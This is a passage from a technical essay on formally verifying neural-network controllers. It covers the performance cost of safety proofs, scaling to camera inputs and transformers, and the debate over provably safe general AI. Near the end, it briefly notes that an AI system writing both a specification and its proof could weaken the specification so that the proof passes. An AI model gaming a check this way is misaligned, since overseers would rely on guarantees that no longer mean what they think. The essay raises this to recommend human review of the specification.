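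*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) finds the same sensitivity. In one set of tests, a safeguard that corrected actions without any penalty intervened 170 times on average, and the controller scored −177. A penalty with a weight of 0.5 cut the interventions to about 0.5 and raised the score to −25, but with a weight of 2 the score fell back to −156. A version that builds the safeguard into the policy, with a different form of penalty, scored between −7 and about −8 at every weight tested. Most of the loss in the first setup therefore came from the training, but a team that tried only that setup would have attributed it to the guarantee.

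The controller also needs to train with the safeguard it will have in service. *FAITH* (2026) trains a policy together with a learned safety filter, which is not formally proven. A policy trained without the filter's corrections earned less reward because it had not adapted to them.

### Why some guarantees cost nothing

On the pendulum, Hamilton and colleagues' ordinary PPO controllers scored 987.3 out of 1,000, and those trained with a safeguard and penalty scored 987.6. The safeguard never intervened in the final tests. The task is to keep the pendulum upright and the safety rule is that it must not lean too far, so any controller that does the task well also obeys the rule.

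A guarantee does not always reduce performance, even when the task and the rule conflict. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a sufficiently permissive filter does not lower the performance that training eventually reaches. If a filter blocks only actions that no safe controller would take, the best safe controller is still available. In tests on two tasks with five seeds each, no violations occurred during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of unconstrained controllers. The theorem does not cover how long training takes.

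Filters in practice are often stricter than that. Suppose a robot can stop safely at its charger, which is 0.3 m from a wall. If a cautious calculation excludes every position within 0.5 m of the wall from the safe set, the filter will prevent the robot from charging, however well its controller is trained. The engineers would need to calculate the safe set more accurately or move the charger.

Constraints can also make learning easier. Pranger and Könighofer tested an agent that had to reach a goal while avoiding an adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary, and its reward stayed low throughout training. The shielded agent did not have to learn to escape by trial and error, so its training could focus on reaching the goal.

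*Learning When to Act* (2026) found a similar benefit for controllers that also choose how long to wait before the next action. Longer waits reduce communication. Without runtime assurance, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on cart-pole and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a quadrotor. However, the experiment removed runtime assurance and its penalty together. Given Hamilton and colleagues' results, the penalty may account for much of the benefit.

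Even constraining a controller's actions can improve its performance. Hobbs and colleagues found that limiting a satellite controller to a few fixed levels of thrust worked better than continuous thrust for inspecting another satellite, which needs only occasional adjustments to the orbit. Continuous thrust worked better for docking, which needs frequent fine corrections.

These are mostly small simulated tasks for which engineers can calculate a large safe set. They show that a guarantee doesn't always reduce performance, but a designer still has to measure any loss on the actual task.

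### Accuracy and certified accuracy

Image classifiers show how easy it is to misjudge the performance given up for a proof. Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained to be easy to certify. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small colour photographs. A disturbance of 2/255 means that every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to 2. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves no allowed disturbance can cause it to classify differently. The last column adds the undecided images to the certified ones.

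| Images and disturbance | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds | Highest possible certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
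| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

Both figures in the first row describe the same network, which classifies 83.54% of undisturbed images correctly. The 17.5-point gap between them is a loss only if the system has to discard every answer that it can't certify.

To measure how much accuracy the special training loses compared with ordinary training, a designer would have to train the same network both ways. The table does show, however, that strengthening the guarantee by raising the allowed disturbance from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered the normal network's ordinary accuracy by 26 points.

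The verifier's time limit also affects the figures. At 2/255, certified accuracy is almost six points lower for the wider network, but the verifier left far more images undecided for that network, so it could be the more robust of the two.

### Computing time and engineering effort

A guarantee can also take processor time. In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) tested four safeguards on a docking controller that ignores speed limits. All four kept the satellite within its limits. The fastest used a precomputed safe set to determine when to switch to a backup controller. Using the same kind of set to correct the controller's action took 3.25 times as long as the fastest method. Simulating the backup during operation took 11.3 times as long with switching and 13.3 times as long with correction. The study compares computing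 times but not docking times or fuel use, so its results don't show which safeguard performs best overall.

Engineering effort is harder to compare, and the simpler design doesn't always take more of it. In *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) examined eight systems, including a cruise control and a rocket lander, each in one version with a classical controller and one with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The models with learned controllers had on average 25.7% more functional blocks and 20.5% more connections between blocks. These counts are only a rough guide to effort. A project can get a better estimate by logging the hours its engineers spend on the specification, the plant model, failed proofs and new proofs after each change.

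### A rule for deciding

A designer should choose the provable controller if the performance it gives up is worth less than the harm it avoids. The calculation has to allow for the chance that one of the proof's assumptions is false. Let

- $C$ be the yearly value of the lost performance, plus a yearly share of the extra engineering cost,
- $H$ be the harm from one accident, in money,
- $a$ be the expected number of accidents a year with the unproved controller, counting only the kind that the proof rules out,
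- $q$ be the chance that an assumption of the proof is false, and
- $b$ be the expected number of such accidents a year with the provable controller if an assumption is false.

The provable controller is the better choice when

$$C < H\,(a - q\,b).$$

All the figures in the following example are invented. A warehouse can run its robots with a fast, unproved controller or a slower, provable one. The slower one loses deliveries worth 600,000 dollars a year and adds 100,000 dollars a year in engineering, so $C$ is 700,000. A serious collision costs 2 million dollars, and the fast controller causes one every two years. The engineers put the chance of a false assumption at 10%. If one is false, they expect the slower robots to collide as often as the fast ones. The harm avoided is then

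$$2{,}000{,}000 \times (0.5 - 0.1 \times 0.5) = 900{,}000$$

dollars a year, which is more than 700,000, so the warehouse should choose the provable controller. Modest changes to the figures can reverse the answer:

| Change to the example | Yearly cost | Harm avoided per year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700,000 | 900,000 | Provable |
| The chance of a false assumption is 40% | 700,000 | 600,000 | Unproved |
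| Either controller would have 0.3 collisions a year where the example has 0.5 | 700,000 | 540,000 | Unproved |
| The chance of a false assumption is 40%, but better training halves the lost deliveries | 400,000 | 600,000 | Provable |

Nobody will know $q$ precisely, so it helps to work out the value at which the answer changes, which is 30% in the original example. The engineers then only have to judge whether the chance of a false assumption is above or below 30%.

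The proof can also change how people behave. Suppose the warehouse's managers remove its safety fences because they trust the proof, and a false assumption would now lead to 1.5 collisions a year. The harm avoided falls to 700,000 dollars, which eliminates the provable controller's advantage.

A third design may be better than either controller. Suppose the warehouse could keep the fast controller and add a verified backup for 350,000 dollars a year. The proof would rely on more sensors, so the chance of a false assumption would rise to 20%. The backup would avoid 800,000 dollars of harm, for a net gain of 450,000, versus 200,000 for the slower controller. A designer should therefore compare the net gains of all the available designs.

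The accident rate $a$ is often the hardest figure to find, because testing can't establish very low rates. But sometimes a rough upper limit is enough. $N$ years without a collision give 95% confidence that the fast controller's rate is below about $3/N$ a year, so the proof avoids at most $3H/N$ of harm a year. Under the original figures, that limit falls below the cost after about 8.6 collision-free years. Proof is most valuable where a single accident does enormous harm. If a collision cost 200 million dollars instead of 2 million, the limit would take about 860 collision-free years to fall below the cost.

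The rule compares totals without accounting for who gains and who gets hurt. In the warehouse, the company earns the money from faster deliveries, while the workers are the ones the robots hit. A regulator may reasonably set a maximum accident rate first and let the company use the rule only to choose among designs that meet it.

### When the weaker controller does harm

A serious objection is that a weaker controller can hurt people too. For example, engineers might limit an automatic brake to a few radar measurements so that they can verify it. The brake could then miss a pedestrian whom a camera and a large neural network would have detected. In the warehouse, workers might have to carry more boxes by hand if the robots are slower. If the extra injuries cost 300,000 dollars a year, the total cost of the provable controller rises to 1 million, and the warehouse should keep the fast one.

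None of the comparisons above measured this kind of harm. The closest evidence comes from *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains controllers from recorded data. With little data on an icy-lake task, the shielded controllers avoided every unsafe state but never reached the goal. In a game this only lowers the score, but a rescue drone that behaved the same way would never reach the person it was sent to help. Krasowski and colleagues warn of the same problem with a car that stays safe by standing at the side of the road forever.

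Waiting for a proof can also lead to more deaths. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a new system would prevent five deaths a year and cause 0.5 through its own faults. A proof would remove those faults but delay the system by two years. The delay would lead to nine more deaths, and the proof would then prevent one death every two years, so it would take 18 years to offset the delay.

This is a good reason to include the harm from lost capability in $C$, but it does not show that the stronger controller is the better choice. The example depends on the figure of 0.5 deaths a year, and ordinary testing tends to miss rare faults. If the system would cause four deaths a year, the delay leads to two deaths and the proof prevents as many in six months. People who argue for early deployment should have to support their estimate of the system's faults as carefully as their estimate of its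 benefits.

Designers can often avoid choosing between performance and proof by deploying the more capable controller early with a verified backup, or only in conditions where its failures do little harm. In aviation, skipping the proof may not save time, because EASA's current limits would probably keep an unproved collision-avoidance network off the aircraft.

Designers can also add a requirement to the specification that rules out missed interventions. For the automatic brake, the specification could require braking whenever a pedestrian is in the car's path and the car can still stop. If the radar-only brake can't meet that requirement, designers will discover the weakness when the proof fails, before the brake goes into service.

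## How far proofs scale with sensors, dimensions and model size

Before putting a camera or a language model in the control loop, a designer needs to know whether anyone can prove anything useful about it. Reports that verification has "scaled up" can mislead, because four things can grow and progress on one often does little for the others. The network can have more units, the plant can have more state variables, the controller can receive raw sensor data such as pixels instead of a few measurements, and the specification can cover more of the world, such as every pedestrian near a car as well as the car in front.

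### State variables and broader specifications

A grid with 100 points for each of $n$ state variables has $100^n$ points, which is a million for three variables and a trillion for six. At a million points a second, checking the whole grid takes one second for three variables, 11.6 days for six, and about 32,000 years for nine. Researchers call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.

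A verifier that bounds whole cells can use large cells where the plant is far from danger and small ones only near the edge of the safe set. In six dimensions, however, that edge is a five-dimensional surface, so covering it at the same resolution still takes about $100^5$, or ten billion, cells. Methods that exploit the form of the plant's equations can do better, but the competition's certificate benchmarks stop at six state variables.

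A broader specification usually adds variables. Each pedestrian on flat ground has two position coordinates and two velocity coordinates, so including one more pedestrian multiplies the grid by 100 million. Rules about the order of events also add states. Suppose a robot must inspect 20 rooms, in any order, before it returns to its charger. The verifier has to track which rooms the robot has visited, which adds $2^{20}$, or about a million, possibilities for each position of the robot. Marzari and colleagues warn that adding such a rule can make the model exponentially larger.

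### Large image networks

Network size has been the most manageable of the four. In VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, about ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Three other tools each proved 15 or 16 of the properties. Some of the properties allow a change to a single pixel, and others allow small changes to all 150,528 colour values in the image.

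But each property covers one photograph and its close neighbours. A proof guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same when that photograph's colours change slightly. Ladner and colleagues describe another benchmark, in which networks identify objects from an indoor robot's camera and the properties allow for camera movement. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples to six. However, the movements are on the order of 10 micrometres or 0.00025 degrees. A robot travelling at one metre per second covers 10 micrometres in a hundred-thousandth of a second, long before the camera takes its next picture.

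The narrow range is probably also why these proofs succeed, since small input regions give tight bounds. The same network becomes much harder to verify over a wider range.

A proof attempt can also fail because the property is false. No tool proved any property of the competition's three traffic-sign classifiers, although these have at most 1.8 million weights. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties. One classifier recognises 96% of German signs correctly, so high accuracy did not make it robust.

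### Transformers and language models

Language models and many recent vision systems use an architecture called the transformer. Its main step, attention, lets each piece of the input take a weighted average of information from the other pieces. The network computes the weights from the input, and they add up to 1.

This step is awkward to verify because the weights depend on each other. Suppose two pieces both have the value 10 and each weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The weights sum to 1, so the weighted average is exactly 10. Interval arithmetic treats the weights as independent and gives a range from 8 to 12. This error can grow from layer to layer.

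A verifier can avoid this by writing the weights as $0.5 + 0.1\beta$ and $0.5 - 0.1\beta$, where $\beta$ lies between −1 and 1. The two $\beta$ terms cancel, and the average is 10 again. A set described by a centre plus terms that several quantities can share is called a zonotope. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a zonotope verifier to language models, and *ZonoGPT* (2026), by Duong, Le and Nguyen, works towards a set representation for large GPT-family models. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) covers only the attention weights and computes their exact worst case, given a range for each score used to calculate them.

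So far, verifiers have succeeded mostly on very small transformers or very small disturbances. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP have only two or three layers and about 70,000 weights, and they classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly. For a disturbance of 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark and left out images that a basic method could verify, so the result understates what the tool can do. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the benchmark contains few if any false properties that could expose a faulty verifier, and ACT gave wrong answers on two other benchmarks.

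*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports results for GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. The method tries to certify that the most likely next word, or part of a word, stays the same when the numbers representing the text change slightly. It multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of samples for a change of 0.002, but tests found some unsound certificates. A factor of 2.0 eliminated these but lowered the certified share to 40%. Because the factor was chosen by testing, the certificates are not proofs, and a change of 0.002 is almost certainly too small to turn one word into another.

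Memory also limits the size of network that can be verified. Standard tools must fit all of a network's weights and the slopes of the bounding lines on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, spread them over several processors, which allows larger networks but does not tighten the bounds.

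Engineers can also leave the language model unverified and check only a small classifier applied to its output. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 weights uses them to detect, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The researchers generated rewordings of each question, drew the smallest box around the resulting numbers, and asked for a proof that the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But some points in a box may match no real sentence, and rewordings the researchers didn't generate may fall outside it. There is also no agreed mathematical definition of "all sentences with the same meaning", whereas pixels have an obvious measure of closeness.

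For the largest language models, *Vertex-Softmax* lists guarantees about filters around the model, typical prompts, or the actions a monitor allows. None covers the network's own worst-case behavior. A designer can still put such a model under a verified backup if the plant has one.

### A runway seen through a camera

Raw sensor data can make even a tiny control problem hard to verify. In the standard example, an aircraft taxies at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. The state has two variables, the sideways distance from the centreline and the heading error. A network estimates both from images taken by a wing camera, and a simple formula sets the steering in proportion to the estimates.

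Verifying this loop requires a description of which pictures can arise at each position. Even a greyscale picture of 8 by 16 pixels with 256 shades has about $10^{308}$ possible versions, almost all of them noise. A proof covering all of them would almost certainly fail, because some pattern of noise would steer the aircraft off the runway. But nobody has a formula that would limit the proof to the pictures a real runway can produce.

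*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), by Sydney Katz and colleagues, replaced the camera with a generative model, a network trained to produce the images the camera would capture. Its inputs are the two state variables and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent everything else that varies between images. Together, the generator and the controller form one network with four inputs instead of 128. The researchers divided the starting states into 16,384 cells and could then use ordinary closed-loop methods.

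*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) also had to simplify its images. It reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to 8-by-16 greyscale, then replaced the generator that imitates the camera with a smaller network that imitates the generator. The proof therefore covers the smaller network's images rather than real camera images.

To apply the proof to a real aircraft, engineers need one more premise. Let $h(s, \xi)$ be the real picture in state $s$ under conditions $\xi$, such as the light and the weather. Let $g(s, z)$ be the generated picture with extra inputs $z$, and let $u$ be the controller. It is enough that

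$$\forall s\ \ \forall \xi\ \ \exists z:\quad u(h(s,\xi)) = u(g(s,z)),$$

so that every real picture leads to a steering command that the proof has already considered. Nobody has proved this premise. If the generator never learned to draw a long shadow across the centreline, the proof may not cover what the controller does when it meets one. Engineers can photograph the runway from known positions and check that each command falls inside the verified range, but that is testing, with all its usual limits.

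In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) make the premise easier to judge by using physical quantities, such as the lighting, as their generator's extra inputs. A reader can therefore tell which conditions the proof is meant to cover. The generator also produces more faithful images with far fewer weights. However, they trained and tested it on simulated images, and no formal guarantee connects it to a real camera.

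They ran their verifier on a car that must brake before it reaches a stationary obstacle. They divided the state space, which again has two variables (distance and speed), into 10,000 cells. With greyscale pictures and an earlier generator, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found failures in the other 3,464. Under the braking limits they give, even full braking from the start would be too late in about 31% of the starting states, so no controller could have prevented most of these failures. An earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. Settling every cell took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

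For colour pictures, they used their own generator and settled over 80% of the cells in 550 hours. They also had to replace the network that estimates distance because the original used attention. In a separate test, they compared three such networks by counting how many cells the verifier could prove safe in about ten hours.

| Distance-reading network | Weights | Average error | Cells proved safe |
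|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 0.384 m | 120 |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 0.383 m | 55 |
| Original size, with attention | 1.73 million | 0.166 m | 10 |

The most accurate network was also the hardest to verify. Compared with it, the convolutional network yields twelve times as many proved cells for the same computing time, but the car misjudges distances by more than twice as much.

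### Proving the camera and the aircraft separately

Engineers can split a large proof into smaller ones with assume-guarantee reasoning. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed this for systems with neural networks. If component $M_1$ has property $P$ whenever assumption $A$ holds, and component $M_2$ guarantees $A$, then the two together have property $P$:

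$$\frac{M_1 \models A \rightarrow P \qquad M_2 \models A}{M_1 \parallel M_2 \models P}.$$

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) puts the controller and the plant in $M_1$, and the camera and the perception network in $M_2$.

In a simplified version of the taxiing example, the aircraft is $p$ metres from the centreline and the network's estimate is $\hat{p}$. Each second the controller moves the aircraft back by half the estimate, and the wind pushes it up to 3 metres either way. If the estimate is wrong by at most $E$ metres, the next distance is at most

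$$\frac{|p|}{2} + \frac{E}{2} + 3.$$

When the aircraft is within 10 metres of the line, this is at most $8 + E/2$, so the aircraft stays within 10 metres as long as $E$ is at most 4. The proof doesn't involve pixels, and the limit on $E$ gives the perception team a definite target.

After splitting the proof, the team still has to show that the network meets this target in every picture the camera can take, which is the same hard problem as before. But if the team replaces the network, it only needs a new argument about the network's errors, because the proof about the aircraft still holds.

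The main difficulty is finding an assumption loose enough for the network to satisfy but strict enough for the plant proof to succeed. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the assumption may have to be statistical and should state the sensor quality and conditions it relies on. They also want the perception component to report "unknown" when those conditions fail. At 20 pictures a second, an error limit that holds for 99.9% of pictures still fails about once every 50 seconds. One bad estimate may do no harm, but the same shadow can spoil many pictures in a row.

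The two halves can also fail to match if separate teams write the assumption in different languages. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) addresses this with a language called Vehicle. An engineer states the network's property once, and Vehicle translates it into a training penalty, a query for a network verifier, and a premise for a theorem prover, where the engineer proves that the whole system is safe.

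### What cheaper proofs would change

Writing proofs and proof tools used to take years of expert work, and AI is quickly reducing that work. Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in VNN-COMP 2026, was mostly AI-written. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People can trust such a proof without reading every line, as long as the checker is sound and the top-level theorem means what they think it means.

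For controllers, this could remove much of the labour in the theorem-proving half of a split proof. AI might also find invariant sets and certificates that human engineers would miss. A team could redo the proof after every software update, or try ten versions of an assumption to learn which ones the safety argument needs. The proofs would still require computation, although better algorithms can reduce the amount. It would also remain impossible to prove a false property, such as the claim that the original ACAS Xu networks prevent every collision in their operating range.

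The plant model and the specification are harder to improve this way. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated exactly without measuring anything, but a braking proof depends on a figure for tyre grip, and Lean would accept a logically valid proof that used the dry-road figure for a wet road. Some plants are also poorly understood. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes using sonar, without GPS, in currents its engineers can only partly predict.

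In the warehouse example from the previous section, the yearly cost of the provable controller would fall from 700,000 to 600,000 dollars if proofs and engineering were free, but the chance that an assumption is false would not change.

AI can also help with models and specifications. Zheng and colleagues expect it to draft requirements and point out missing assumptions, but they want engineers to check the results independently. Having one AI system both write the specification and prove that it holds is risky, because the easiest way to make a proof succeed is often to weaken the specification or narrow the operating conditions. A team should therefore settle the specification before the proof search begins and have a person review every later change.

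### The dispute over general AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof from controllers to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification in that model. The logic is the same as for the water tank, but the plant could include people, markets and computer networks. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only path to controllable general AI.

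In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, and that a proof about the physical world is only as good as the model and measurements behind it. For the threats people worry about most, such as an engineered disease, a strong guarantee would need models of biology and human behaviour far more detailed than any we have.

Supporters can answer that a model does not have to be complete. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* asks only for enough detail for the specification at hand, and recommends overestimating the possible effects where feasible. The water-tank proof, for example, needs only an upper limit on the rain, not a weather forecast. This is a good answer when someone can justify the limit. But for a general AI that talks to millions of people, nobody knows how to set a limit on what those people might do that is both true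 and tight enough to prove anything.

Another hope is to learn the model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) envisages agents that would build a predictive model and a simpler symbolic version of it for verification. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error this simplification introduces. But Yu (2026) reviews 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe, because errors elsewhere in the system can also lead to unsafe decisions. Average accuracy is an especially weak basis for a proof because engineers measure it in situations they have data for, while an AI that searches hard for a high score may end up in exactly the situations where the model is wrong.

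The evidence from controllers supports Dickson's position on general AI, at least for now. Proving a camera-guided car safe took over a thousand hours of computing, even with only two state variables, one stationary obstacle and a simulated camera. The evidence also suggests the approach is worth pursuing in narrower settings, where engineers already have good models. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded such work through its Safeguarded AI programme.

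A narrow specification can still matter a great deal. Engineers could plausibly prove that a DNA synthesiser's software never starts an order without a valid approval, because that property concerns only the software. They could not prove that every approved order is harmless, so the people who grant approvals would still have to judge that.
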